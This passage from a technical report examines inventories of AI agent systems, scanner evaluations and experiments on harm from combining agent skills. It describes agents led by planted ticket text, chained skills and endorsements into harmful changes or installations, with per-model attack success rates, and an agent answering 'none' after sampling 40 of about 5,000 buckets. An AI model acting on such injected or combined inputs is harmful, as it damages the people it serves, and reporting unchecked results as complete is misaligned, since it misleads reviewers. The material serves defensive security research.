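Teams also need to agree on whose point of view determines the direction of a data flow. According to the programming documentation on HexDocs, CycloneDX, a common format for software inventories, classes flows as inbound, outbound, bi-directional or unknown, with the direction relative to the service. A request from an assistant to a booking service is therefore inbound, although the assistant's developers would probably call it outbound.

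### Two complete records

The table below shows the completed records for the scheduling connection and the ticket link. The details are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | Scheduling connection | Ticket link |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Support assistant, scheduling vendor, staff calendars | Support assistant, ticket system, billing agent |
| Identity | Assistant: a key for the vendor's API. Vendor: an OAuth token that the office manager approved | Each agent has its own account in the ticket system |
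| Scopes | Key: make, change and cancel bookings. Token: read and write calendars | Assistant: "ticket editor" role. Billing agent: "reader" role for the billing queue |
| Effective permissions | The vendor can read and change 40 calendars, including private notes | The assistant can read, create and edit tickets in every queue. The billing agent can read billing tickets |
| Permissions the task needs | See free times and add appointments in 12 calendars | The assistant creates billing tickets. The billing agent reads them |
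| Data class | Customer contact details: private. Appointments: internal | Customer details and refund requests: private |
| Direction | Assistant → vendor; vendor → assistant; vendor → calendars; calendars → vendor | Assistant → tickets; tickets → assistant; tickets → billing agent |
| Credential lifetime | Key: no expiry. Token: one hour, with automatic renewal until somebody revokes the grant | Both accounts: new key every 90 days |
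| Approval rule | None for bookings | None. The billing agent can issue a refund without a person's approval |
| Supplier | The scheduling vendor | The ticket software company; the company's own developers for both agents |
| Owner | Head of customer support | Head of finance |
| Evidence | Grant list, vendor contract, network logs | Both agents' configurations, role settings in the ticket system |
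| Date checked | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| Gaps | The vendor withholds the names of its subcontractors | Unknown whether other programs can write to the billing queue |

The scheduling record confirms that the vendor's token can read the calendars as well as write to them, which the earlier graph assumed. The token covers 40 calendars although bookings involve only 12 people, so the company could narrow it without affecting the service. The token also depends on the office manager's account. If she leaves and the company closes her account, bookings may stop working, and the cause would be hard to guess without this record.

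The ticket record adds an arrow to the graph. The developers intended the assistant only to create tickets, but the "ticket editor" role also lets it read them. This opens no route to an asset today, but the leak described earlier is now only one change away. If someone changed the billing agent to note payment details on tickets, the assistant could pass them to an outside sender. The person making that change would have no reason to look at the assistant's role.

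Writing "none" under the approval rule shows a reviewer that somebody checked, which a blank field does not. Where a rule exists, the record should also name what enforces it. An instruction in the billing agent's prompt to ask a supervisor about large refunds is a weak control if the payment system would accept the refund without approval. The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action.

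### From separate records to a maintained graph

To link the records, the company needs one identifier for each component. The scheduling vendor might appear under its legal name in the contract, a product name in the configuration and a string of random characters in the grant list. If one record calls the ticket queue "support escalations" and another calls it "billing inbox", the graph will show two separate queues, which is as harmful as a missing connection. Identifying software poses a similar problem. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that software names and identifiers seem straightforward but have been the subject of several papers.

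Each permitted direction then becomes an arrow. Dependencies need a different kind of arrow, because a component's outage affects everything that relies on it, whether or not any content travels there. For example, if the calendar service fails, the assistant can't book appointments, even though it has no direct connection to the calendars.

The owner should be someone who can answer questions about the connection and switch it off. Choosing an owner is harder when the connection links two teams. Customer support runs the agent that writes the tickets, but finance loses the money if a ticket is false. The record above lists the head of finance as the owner because the team that would bear the loss has the stronger reason to keep the record accurate.

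Next, the company compares the inventory with what is running. The agencies recommend a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to its authorised roles. They advise organisations to reconcile it periodically with the live agents, and to refuse access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not in it. They also recommend a registry of third-party components and a list of approved tools and versions. The comparison can turn up several kinds of mismatch:

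- An agent is running but is not in the registry. The company refuses it access and finds out who started it.
- An agent is in the registry but no longer runs. The company revokes its credentials, because they would still work for anyone who stole them.
- An agent is in both places but has different permissions. The company either removes the extra permissions or approves them and corrects the record.

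Refusing unregistered agents works only if something checks every request, so the agencies recommend a central point that verifies identity and authorisation each time. Agents also need their own identities, because if an employee runs an unregistered agent under her login, its requests look like hers and pass the check. The agencies want every agent to have unique keys or certificates, but this doesn't stop an employee from lending an agent her password. Their advice is expert judgement, and they offer no measurements of how many unregistered agents a registry catches.

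Short-lived agents are also difficult to inventory. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a system may create an agent for one task, delegate authority to it and remove it when the task is done. They conclude that a bill of materials can list an AI system's components but can't fully capture its state at a particular moment. A weekly comparison would miss an agent that existed for two minutes. One way to deal with this is to register the program that creates the agents, along with the broadest permissions it can give them.

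Finally, an inventory has to be updated when the system changes. CISA recommends a new SBOM for every software version or update. *Inspect with AgBOM*, a draft from the software security foundation OWASP, goes further for agents, calling for an update whenever an agent, MCP server, tool, model, memory or knowledge source appears, disappears or changes its capabilities. It does not list changes to credentials or approval rules as triggers.

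*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) calls such changes "agentic authority drift". An agent's authority can grow while its model, code and software dependencies stay the same, for instance when someone adds a tool with write access, widens a credential's scope or relaxes an approval requirement. If the inventory stores each version as structured data, a program can compare two versions and flag the differences. Dutta and Moharir's program flagged every change in their tests. But the comparison would miss the office manager's new group if the inventory recorded only the token's scopes. The company would need to recalculate effective permissions whenever the rights of a person behind a token change.

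Hosted models and services can also change without the customer doing anything. CISA acknowledges that online software changes often, and that a new SBOM for each change might overwhelm both the producer and the operator. It suggests that an API could supply snapshots instead. For a hosted language model, the company can at least record the version at each check, or mark it as unknown if the supplier doesn't state one.

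### What the published specifications record

The best-known specifications have no place for much of the information in the two records. The general SBOM minimum elements of July 2026 have 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author and date, and eight describe each component, including its name, version and licence. None records a permission, a credential or an approval rule. The dependency field is also too narrow for an inventory of an AI system, because it covers only software that a component includes. The support assistant, for example, depends on a separate ticket system. CISA says that AI systems may need additional elements but adds none, and refers readers to the G7's work.

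That work is the "SBOM for AI" minimum elements, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026. They supplement the general elements and fall into seven clusters: metadata, system-level properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The most useful element for tracing access paths is "System data flow", in the system-level cluster. It describes how data moves between components, and its examples include the APIs of external services and the protocols agents use to communicate with each other. The scheduling connection and the ticket link would both belong there. However, a link to a document satisfies the element, so the data flow could be recorded only as a diagram in a PDF file, which a person could follow but a path search could not use.

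The G7 elements have no separate field for permissions. "Access controls", "API authentication" and role-based access appear only as examples of what a producer might mention under "Security controls". Credential scope and approval gates do not appear. The working group considered adding an element for a system's level of autonomy, which it thought could help assess the impact of a compromise. It left the element out, noting that different jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

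The G7 document states that its elements are not mandatory and create no requirements, standards or legislation. Friedman and Leiserson argue that this makes the elements hard to treat as a baseline, but CISA's general elements create no new requirements either, and CISA still calls them the baseline an SBOM should meet. Their stronger argument is that elements such as "Security controls" are too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. Friedman, who led CISA's SBOM work until July 2025, made a similar criticism in comments to Infosecurity Magazine, although he liked much of the document.

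AgentRiskBOM, which Dutta and Moharir proposed in June 2026, starts from the question of what an agent may do. It refers to existing SBOMs for software and model details, and adds ten groups of fields:

- agent identity, including the owner and purpose
- the model
- prompts and policies
- tools, with their permissions and side effects
- memory and data
- orchestration, such as network access and sandboxing
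- autonomy and authority, including approval gates and an emergency stop
- relations between agents
- audit logs
- provenance, meaning who or what generated the record and when

The next table compares these specifications with the fields in the two example records.

| Field in the example records | General SBOM elements | G7 elements for AI | AgentRiskBOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | None | API authentication, as an example of a security control | Passing of identity between agents |
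| Permissions | None | Access controls, as an example of a security control | Tool permissions and risk tier |
| Credential scope | None | None | Yes |
| Credential lifetime | None | None | Rotation of credentials |
| Data class | None | Sensitivity of datasets | Yes |
| Direction | None | System data flow | Not among the listed fields |
| Approval rule | None | None | Yes |
| Supplier | Component producer | Producers of the system and its models | Tool source and model provider |
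| Owner | None | None | Yes |
| Date | Date of the SBOM | Dates of the SBOM, system and models | Date of the record; review date for tools |

Of the three, only AgentRiskBOM has dedicated fields for permissions, credential scope and approval gates. Dutta and Moharir conclude much the same in their own comparison, where they score SBOMs and two kinds of AI inventory zero on each of these features. Their scores call for some caution because they were comparing their own format with others, but the CISA and G7 documents largely support the zeros. The G7 document's mention of access controls might earn half a point, their score for partial coverage.

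CycloneDX covers the direction of data better than AgentRiskBOM does. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) makes version 1.7 of the format a formal standard. The format describes services as well as software components, and an entry for a service can include its address, whether it requires authentication, whether data crosses a trust boundary, and the class and direction of each data flow. The inventory also covers the services' reliance on other services. An authentication requirement means that callers must prove who they are, but it doesn't show what they may do afterwards.

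The next version is meant to fill part of this gap. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announces fields for what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval. A separate part of the record will describe what the agent has done, so a reviewer could compare the two. The announcement doesn't mention the scope or lifetime of credentials. It gives autumn 2026 as the release date and December as the expected date of Ecma's approval.

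SPDX is the other widely used format. The overview of its AI profile on SPDX's website describes an inventory of software components with their versions, licences and security references. The overview does not mention permissions or approvals, but the format may still have room for them. OWASP's AgBOM draft is meant to extend both formats. For each tool it lists a name, a description, a scheme and an endpoint, but it has no parameter for permissions, credentials or approval. Only its CycloneDX version has reached working draft.

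For now, a company would have to combine formats. It could keep an SBOM for its software, describe data flows as CycloneDX services, and add fields like AgentRiskBOM's for what each agent may do. AgentRiskBOM is a proposal by two researchers that no standards body backs, so it makes sense to borrow its fields without depending on its file format. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that AgentRiskBOM depends on accurate declarations and that an incomplete record can obscure risk.

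### The inventory as a map for attackers

A complete inventory would be useful to an attacker. The ticket record shows that text from strangers can reach an agent that issues refunds without approval. Without the record, an outsider would have to discover this by trial and error and might set off an alarm.

An inventory has to record a credential's scope and expiry date, but it can easily avoid some of the danger by leaving out the credential itself. For each prompt, AgentRiskBOM stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes, so reviewers can tell that a prompt has changed without seeing its wording. Dutta and Moharir argue that companies would not adopt a format that made them disclose proprietary prompts or raw credentials.

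The company can also limit who sees which parts. CISA allows access controls on SBOMs as long as authorised parties can still share them and load them into their security tools. A customer might receive the list of suppliers and data classes but not the list of permissions.

A shared copy should include the reason for each omission. AgentRiskBOM lets authors mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another document. None of these labels fits information that the author knows but won't disclose, so a supplier might hide a known weakness under "unknown". CISA's rule is better because it requires authors to state whether they don't know something or are withholding it. CISA also recommends a process for asking about redacted security information. Recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data. The distinction between unknown and withheld matters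 because many of the largest model suppliers treat their training data as a trade secret, as Friedman and Leiserson note. Friedman and Leiserson would keep such fields in the specification and record the missing answers openly, hoping this will put pressure on suppliers to disclose more.

These measures protect the copies that leave the company. Its own reviewers still need the full version, because a path search doesn't work on redacted permissions, and anyone who steals that version can see all the recorded connections and permissions. Secrecy offers less protection against an attacker who already controls an agent. An agent needs descriptions of its tools to use them, so the attacker can often get it to list them. Without an inventory, the company might know less about the agent's connections than the attacker does.

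The company should still build the inventory, but the objection is a good reason to guard it. The full version should be treated as an asset and have its own record, and no agent that reads mail from strangers should have access to it. The program that collects the data also needs a record, because it can read the login service, the cloud permissions and the network logs, and so has more access than most other components in the company.

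## Tests of inventory tools

Tools can collect much of an inventory automatically, but a company that relies on one needs to know how much it misses. Precision is the share of a tool's findings that are correct, and a company can estimate it by checking a sample of them. Recall is the share of what actually exists that the tool finds. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires a complete list to compare against, which researchers call the ground truth, and a company that needs the tool doesn't have one.

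### Where the ground truth comes from

In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) tested five SBOM generators on programs they had written in six programming languages, so they knew in advance what each program contained. The generators were good at finding components that a package manager had installed, but they missed almost everything that entered a program at build time or runtime. Part of the problem is that official definitions of a component differ. According to Reichmann and colleagues, an API counts as a component under a United States executive order but not under the rules of Germany's cyber security agency. An SBOM that omits the scheduling vendor's API could therefore be complete under the German rules but not under the US order.

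A second approach is to run a program and record everything it loads. Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026), in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, treat this record as the ground truth (GT) and calculate recall, which they call the capture rate:

capture rate = |SBOM ∩ GT| ÷ |GT|

If a program loads 50 modules and the SBOM lists 40 of them, the capture rate is 80%. When Radanliev and colleagues switched off the part of their system that monitors running programs, the system missed dependencies that load late. That result was almost inevitable, because the ground truth came from the same kind of monitoring. The method also penalises a tool for listing a module that the program could have loaded but didn't during the test.

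Evaluators can also check a sample of the items a tool did not flag. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a study of MCP servers, did this for its own scanner. One person labelled 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, along with 120 files in which it had found nothing. Only those 120 files could reveal anything the scanner had missed altogether. For unpinned dependencies, whose versions can change without notice, 39 of 42 warnings were correct.

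### The evaluation of AgentRiskBOM

Dutta and Moharir tested AgentRiskBOM, a record format rather than a scanner, by using it to describe 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. All 13 records passed the format's automatic checks. They also compared it with ordinary SBOMs and with two kinds of inventory for models and training data, AI-BOMs and ML-BOMs.

| Measure | SBOM | AI-BOM | ML-BOM | AgentRiskBOM |
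|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability dimensions covered, out of 16 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 14 |
| Applicable risk categories visible | 10.5% | 20.9% | Not reported | 100% |

A format earned one point for each dimension it fully covered and half a point for each it partly covered. The second measure used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as credential misuse and missing approval. A category counted as visible if the record had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. Nobody attacked the agents, and no reviewers tried to find the risks from the records.

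Dutta and Moharir chose the dimensions and the required fields themselves. They gave AgentRiskBOM full marks and every other format zero on 13 of the 16 dimensions, which cover matters such as tool permissions and approval gates. If those 13 had covered software licences and dataset origins instead, AgentRiskBOM would have come last. The gaps in the older formats are real, but the scores don't show that AgentRiskBOM helps anyone find a risk.

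The test of change detection has a similar weakness. Dutta and Moharir made up to three random changes to each record, and their program found all 33 and classified each one correctly. But every change was an edit to a declared field, so the program only had to compare two versions of a file. If an employee gave the support assistant a new tool without updating its record, the two versions would be identical and the program would find nothing. The test therefore provides little evidence about undeclared connections, and Dutta and Moharir limit the result to changes that the format represents.

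Dutta and Moharir also scored each agent's risk with two different formulas. The rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, but the formulas gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", to only 6 of the 13 agents. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide which agents to review first, not to certify them. Even close agreement between the formulas would be weak evidence that the scores are right, because an error in a record could distort both.

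### Deriving connections from source code

A tool that reads an agent's source code doesn't depend on what people declare. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, AgentFlow, which uses static analysis, meaning it examines code without running it.

Ordinary static analysis follows the calls that one function makes to another, which doesn't work well for agents. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that connects a language model to its tools. They give the agent a list of tools, and the framework runs whichever one the model picks. There may be no line of code in which the billing agent calls the refund tool. AgentFlow therefore includes a catalogue of 143 constructs from five frameworks, with the connections that each construct creates. It builds its graph in three steps:

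1. It finds these constructs in the code and traces each name back to its definition, to establish which tool an entry in an agent's tool list refers to.
2. It links each agent to its model, prompts, tools and memory. If a tool needs approval, it puts the approval rule between the agent and the tool.
3. It links the agents to each other. If one agent writes to a shared memory and another reads it, the graph has a path from the first to the second.

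The graph contains every connection that the code permits, because nobody can predict which tools the model will call. AgentFlow then searches the graph for places where text from a prompt can reach a sensitive tool.

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub and found such risks in 238 of them, or 4.4%. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its reports by hand and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but led to a tool they considered harmless. AgentFlow therefore mapped the connections correctly in 98 of the 100 reports. Seven of the false alarms involved read-only database queries and 13 involved reading local files. Some of these might still matter to a company concerned about disclosure, since an agent that can only read data could reveal a customer's address to a stranger.

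A further check for misses covered 100 agents that had privileged tools but that AgentFlow hadn't reported. Nine had a real risk. AgentFlow missed them mainly because the program attached tools while running, or because developers had written their own wrappers or coordination code instead of using the framework's constructs.

The two samples can't establish AgentFlow's recall without the number of unreported agents, so nine misses in 100 does not mean that it finds 91% of risks. If it had reported 300 agents and left 1,000 agents with privileged tools unreported, then at the sampled rates it would have found 219 real risks and missed 90, for a recall of 71%. If it had left 5,000 unreported instead, it would have missed 450, for a recall of only 33%.

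Wang and colleagues also compared AgentFlow with three other tools that generate inventories of AI components, using 100 of the projects.

| Tool | Components listed | What the inventory connects |
|---|---|---|
| Trusera's AI-BOM | 3,615 | Nothing |
| AgentFlow | 2,295 | Agents to models, prompts, tools, memory and other agents |
| Drako's Agent BOM | 971 | No agents to their parts |
| Cisco's AI BOM | 141 | Mainly agents to models |

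Trusera's tool produced the longest list, but it consisted mostly of models and software packages. It contained no agents or tools, so a path search would have had nothing to follow. These counts don't show how many entries were correct, and Wang and colleagues were comparing their own tool with its competitors.

AgentFlow would probably still miss the most important path in the support system. If the company wrote its two agents as separate programs, each graph would contain only half of the ticket link until somebody combined the two graphs. AgentFlow would also miss the vendor's access to the calendars, because that access comes from a token, not the company's code.

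### AI systems that answer questions about reach

A company might instead give an AI agent read-only access to its systems and ask it what can reach what. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) tested this on a company's live Amazon cloud environment with 28 questions, such as which identities would give an attacker the widest reach. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, investigated the environment with Amazon's command-line tool. A third system, the Sola Security Brain, had a prepared model of the environment, with identities and connections already matched up. Goldberg and colleagues work for Sola Security, which makes that system.

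Because there was no complete set of correct answers, Goldberg and colleagues pooled the factual claims from all three systems. They had a language model weight each claim by its importance for security and check whether it was supported. A system's score was its share of this pool, a measure known as relative recall.

| Questions | Sola Security Brain | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.549 | 0.340 | 0.281 |
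| Access and reachability | 0.474 | 0.300 | 0.274 |
| Blast radius | 0.600 | 0.278 | 0.288 |
| Exposure and cross-account access | 0.638 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

Relative recall leaves out facts that all the systems missed. If the systems together list a pool of 100 equally important facts and one of them lists 55, that system scores 0.55, whether the environment contains 100 such facts or 300. Even the winning system missed nearly half of the pool, and its true recall may be much lower than its score.

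One of Claude Code's answers shows how such a gap can mislead a reviewer. When asked which roles could read the company's storage buckets (cloud file containers), Claude Code answered that no bucket policies existed. In a separate field for caveats, it disclosed that it had sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets. In fact, 65 buckets had policies that granted read access to anyone, although other settings might have blocked some of that access. Even a random sample of 40 would have missed all 65 about 59% of the time. If someone copied that answer into an inventory, the entry would read "none", and later reviewers would assume that someone had checked.

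The Sola system used a cheaper model than the coding agents, so a stronger model doesn't explain its lead. But the coding agents had no security-specific instructions or extra MCP servers, and Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that a fairer test would provide both. Claude Code did best on three questions, including one about which secrets more than one identity can read. Goldberg and colleagues say this is because their model of the environment had not yet indexed the relevant relationships. So a prepared inventory seems to help most with the questions its builders anticipated.

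### Open-source scanners

koda-ai-studio's *agent-bom* is an open-source scanner that follows the chain from an agent to its MCP servers, their tools, the software packages behind them and the credentials they use. It starts with a code repository and the configuration of AI applications such as Claude and Cursor. With further permissions it can also read cloud accounts, container images and login services such as Okta. Its graph distinguishes links it has observed from links it has only modelled, and its documentation cautions that a path doesn't prove anyone has used it. The documentation also has a good rule for reading any scan: "Incomplete evidence is not a clean result".

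The developers of the scanner agent-bom generate its list of supported sources from a file, and an automatic check fails if the list names a source that the scanner has no code for. The check confirms that the code exists, but not that it finds everything in the source. The documentation gives no figures for precision or recall and cites no independent test, so users have little basis for estimating how much the scanner misses.

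Outside researchers have tested some other scanners. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner, which inspects a server's list of tools before an agent runs. The scanner could work on 1,907 recorded sessions but not on another 2,068, in which the agents used built-in tools and there was no MCP server to inspect. The study also tested a product that applies a set of rules to programs as they run. It caught every attack but also flagged every harmless session, because its default rules were meant for servers and reacted to the agent's normal behaviour. The study's main purpose was to present a competing detector, but its finding that 2,068 sessions had no MCP server to inspect does not depend on the researchers' judgment.

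An MCP server's tool descriptions may reveal little about its vulnerabilities. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) compared three approaches on 260 MCP servers, half of which had known vulnerabilities. One approach relied on the descriptions and missed many vulnerabilities because the flaws lay in how the code handled its inputs. The study's own tool, which analyses the code, missed 10 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Several of those 10 had types of flaw that the tool doesn't yet model.

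A scanner can also get a perfect score by leaving the hard cases undecided. *Beyond F1* (2026) tested scanners that look for malicious code in model files. ModelScan had 100% precision and recall on the 67 groups of files for which it reached a verdict, but it reached no verdict on the other 68. The study's counts imply that it flagged only 22 of 70 malicious groups. An inventory tool could mislead in the same way if it skipped every service it couldn't log in to and reported its accuracy on the rest.

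Completeness scores also need careful interpretation, because a completed field can be wrong. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Every record contained all the required fields, but information on limitations, safety risks and environmental impact was often weak or missing. The generator can't fill those gaps because it relies on what each model's publisher provides. *AIGen* (2026) checked the quality of its generator's output and rated 91% of 124 fields "Perfect" or "Good", but the test covered only eight projects, and a "Good" field could have minor omissions.

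Running several scanners helps, but their results can be hard to combine. *After the Party* (2026) studied three scanners on skills for the OpenClaw agent, which are packages of instructions and code that a user can install. Of the 61,990 skills that all three scanners covered, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 446 by all three. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found a similar pattern, partly because the scanners checked for different things. VirusTotal, which combines antivirus engines, flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious. SkillSpector, another scanner, flagged 6.8% of those but raised warnings about 75.3% of the skills judged merely suspicious. The overlap method for estimating missing connections would give a meaningless total here, because it assumes that both sources are meant to list the same items.

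### What each discovery method misses

Most of these tools use one of three methods. Static analysis reads code, configuration scanning reads settings and permission lists, and runtime observation records what a system does.

| What the inventory should include | Static analysis | Configuration scanning | Runtime observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools loaded at run time | Misses tools that the code doesn't name | Misses tools added after the scan | Finds tools that load during the observation |
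| Permissions held by a vendor | Misses them, because the vendor runs its own code | Finds them if the scan includes the login service's list of grants | Misses them unless the vendor uses them and the service logs it |
| Paths that nobody uses during the observation | Finds them if the code follows patterns it recognises | Finds the permissions, but may not show how they connect | Misses them |

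Many agents load tools at run time. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of 13 coding agents and found that only six fixed their full set of tools at the start. Codex CLI rebuilds the set for every request to the model, so it can gain a tool in the middle of a session. A scan of its code would find the mechanism for adding tools but not the tools a particular user will add.

A configuration file can also list tools that the model can't use. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) used an MCP server for ServiceNow, a platform for managing company services. The server's configuration file and startup log both showed 93 tools. But 11 of those had no code, and the server added one that wasn't on the list, so the model could use 83. Asking the running server for its tools gave the correct number.

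Vendor permissions are hard to see because the activity happens between two outside services. The calendar service's log may show when the scheduling vendor uses its token, but neither that log nor the list of grants would show where the vendor sends the data next, so the company has to ask the vendor.

Runtime observation is most likely to miss rare events. Suppose the billing agent normally reads tickets but calls an outside fraud-checking service for refunds above £5,000, which happen about twice a year. Two weeks of monitoring would probably miss that service, yet an attacker who can write a ticket might be able to trigger the call at any time by asking for a large refund. Testers can reduce this problem by deliberately exercising the system. The tool in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) first searches a server's code for privileged operations, such as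 running commands or writing files. It can then run the server in an isolated container, send it hostile inputs, and record the commands it runs, the files it accesses and the network connections it makes.

Results from any of these methods also go out of date. *Exposed by Design* (2026) measured 41.6% turnover in three days among MCP servers reachable from the internet. Servers inside a company may change more slowly, but the study couldn't measure those running on a user's own machine, because outsiders can't reach them.

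A company can estimate its tools' recall by planting connections in its own systems and counting how many the tools find. It might set up 20 harmless ones, including a tool that loads only during a session, a token that a test vendor holds, and a link that runs once a month. If the tools find 14, their recall on the planted connections is 70%. Breaking the result down by type would be more useful, because it would show which method to add. The test can still overestimate recall, because people can plant only the kinds of connections they have thought of.

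## Experiments on harm from combined components

An inventory shows which components can influence each other, but not whether that influence leads to harm. Kim and colleagues argue that defending an agent's components one at a time can't remove the risks that come from combining them. Some experiments combine components that each seem harmless and test whether harm results. Others make one component malicious, or plant an attacker's text in its data, and measure how far the damage spreads.

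### The skill-composition study

Much of this research concerns agent skills, such as the OpenClaw packages mentioned earlier. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), a skill contains metadata (such as its name and description), instructions, and resources (such as templates), and may also contain scripts and extra documentation. The agent picks a skill based on its metadata, reads the instructions to check that the skill applies, follows them, and uses the result to finish the task. If a task needs several skills, the agent can pass the output of one to the next.

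Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested three ways this could cause harm:

- **Capability flow.** One skill finds a target and another acts on it. Each of the 150 cases paired a read-only discovery skill with a skill that could change something, such as access permissions or network settings. A trial counted as a successful attack only if the acting skill changed the target that the discovery skill had found.
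- **Trust transfer.** A review skill makes a harmful installation look safe. Each model made 401 installation decisions with an endorsement from the review skill and 401 without one.
- **Authorisation confusion.** The agent treats advice as approval. The main test used 118 decisions in areas such as finance, privacy and human resources, and varied what the agent read before deciding.

All the tests ran in a sandbox with simulated files, services and approvals. An attack did not count as successful if the agent only described a harmful action. The table gives attack success rates in percent. For authorisation confusion, the three figures are the rates of risky approval after unrelated context, a related task description, and strong advice from another skill.

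| Model | Capability flow: acting skill alone → both skills | Trust transfer: no endorsement → endorsement | Authorisation confusion: unrelated → related → strong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6 → 48.1 | Not tested | 2.9 → 10.2 → 17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 → 4.4 | 0 → 96.5 | 9.5 → 7.1 → 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7 → 1.3 | 0 → 25.2 | 2.0 → 10.0 → 17.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 0 → 100 | 8.7 → 9.6 → 13.1 |
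| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3 → 30.0 | 5.5 → 97.8 | 10.0 → 30.1 → 35.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7 → 75.5 | 0 → 100 | 19.4 → 31.9 → 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 → 91.5 | Not tested | 26.9 → 40.6 → 43.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3 → 25.5 | Not tested | 10.5 → 8.9 → 17.4 |
| GLM-5 | 0.7 → 26.4 | Not tested | 20.1 → 40.0 → 52.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | Not tested | Not tested | 47.3 → 81.9 → 88.4 |

In the capability-flow test, the average success rate was zero with the discovery skill alone, 1.4% with the acting skill alone, and 33.6% with both skills and a neutrally worded request. Explicitly telling the agent to use both skills raised the average only to 35.9%, so the models that combined the skills needed little prompting. The two Claude Opus models had no higher success rate with both skills than with the acting skill alone.

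The low rates for single skills follow partly from the scoring. A read-only skill can't make the change that counts as a success, and an acting skill on its own has no discovery skill to give it a target. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines a similar problem in security tests of MCP, where a test can be fully reproducible even though a condition's label partly defines its outcome. The capability-flow results still show that many agents will complete the chain. But "in isolation" means that Xie and colleagues ran each skill alone, not that a security scanner had approved it.

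Endorsements had the largest effect, raising the average rate of harmful installations from 1.1% to 83.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed the capability-flow attack with a neutral request, yet it installed the harmful skill every time after an endorsement, so a good result on one mechanism is weak evidence of safety against another. The endorsement test gives weaker support to the claim in the paper's title, because the skill was itself harmful and a competent reviewer might have rejected it. It is better evidence that agents give endorsements too much weight. In the support system, a ticket in which the assistant says it has checked a refund claim might influence the billing agent in the same way.

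For authorisation confusion, Xie and colleagues report that adding a related task description, with no other skill giving advice, raised the rate of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%, a relative increase of 71.8%. Strong advice from another skill brought the rate to 34.0%, only seven percentage points more. In a separate analysis of 52 cases, the rate was 18.4% when a skill reported plain findings, 35.1% with the related task description, and 14.6% with unrelated context. The wording of the context therefore seems to have mattered more than the presence of a second skill.

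### Path risk and the number of paths

Xie and colleagues define the risk of a path π in a task context h as

r_π(h) = a_π(h) × q_π(h)

A path's risk is a × q, where a is the chance that the agent follows the path and q is the chance that it then reaches a harmful state. If an agent follows a path in 20% of tasks and causes harm in 10% of those, the risk is 2%. An endorsement can raise both factors because it makes the agent more likely to continue and less likely to examine the next action closely.

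The paper then estimates the chance that at least one path causes harm. If there are N paths of length k, with an average risk of r̄, the estimate is

R_k = 1 − (1 − r̄)^N

The term 1 − r̄ is the chance that an average path causes no harm. Raising it to the power N gives the chance that no path causes harm. The length k is the number of skills in the path, not the number of links between them. With n skills, there are up to n choices for each of the k positions, so the number of paths can grow as n^k.

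Suppose an agent has ten skills, any of which can pass its output to any other. Order matters, because a discovery skill has to run before the skill that acts on its findings. If each step uses one skill and no skill is repeated, there are 90 two-step paths and 720 three-step paths.

| Steps | Paths without repeated skills | Paths if skills can repeat | R_k for paths without repeats, if r̄ = 0.1% |
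|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 × 9 = 90 | 10² = 100 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 | 10³ = 1,000 | 51% |

*SkillFuzz* (2026) counts sets of active skills, with each skill either on or off. Ten skills give 1,024 sets, including 45 pairs and 120 triples. This approach suits harms that depend on which skills are active but not on their order.

The jump from 8.6% to 51% depends heavily on keeping the average risk per path at 0.1%. If the agent follows exactly one path per task, and 10% of the paths it follows cause harm, the risk per task is 10% whether it had 90 or 720 paths to choose from. Because the average risk per candidate path falls as the number of candidates rises, the formula gives about 9.5% in both cases. Adding skills increases the risk only if it makes the agent more likely to follow a harmful path. Xie and colleagues call the formula a "risk-accounting approximation" and don't claim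 that real failures are independent.

The n^k growth also depends on nearly every skill being able to pass its output to every other. If each of the ten skills could pass its output to only two others, there would be 20 two-step paths and at most 40 three-step paths. An inventory that records the actual links can therefore rule out most of the candidate paths.

### Public skills and real scanners

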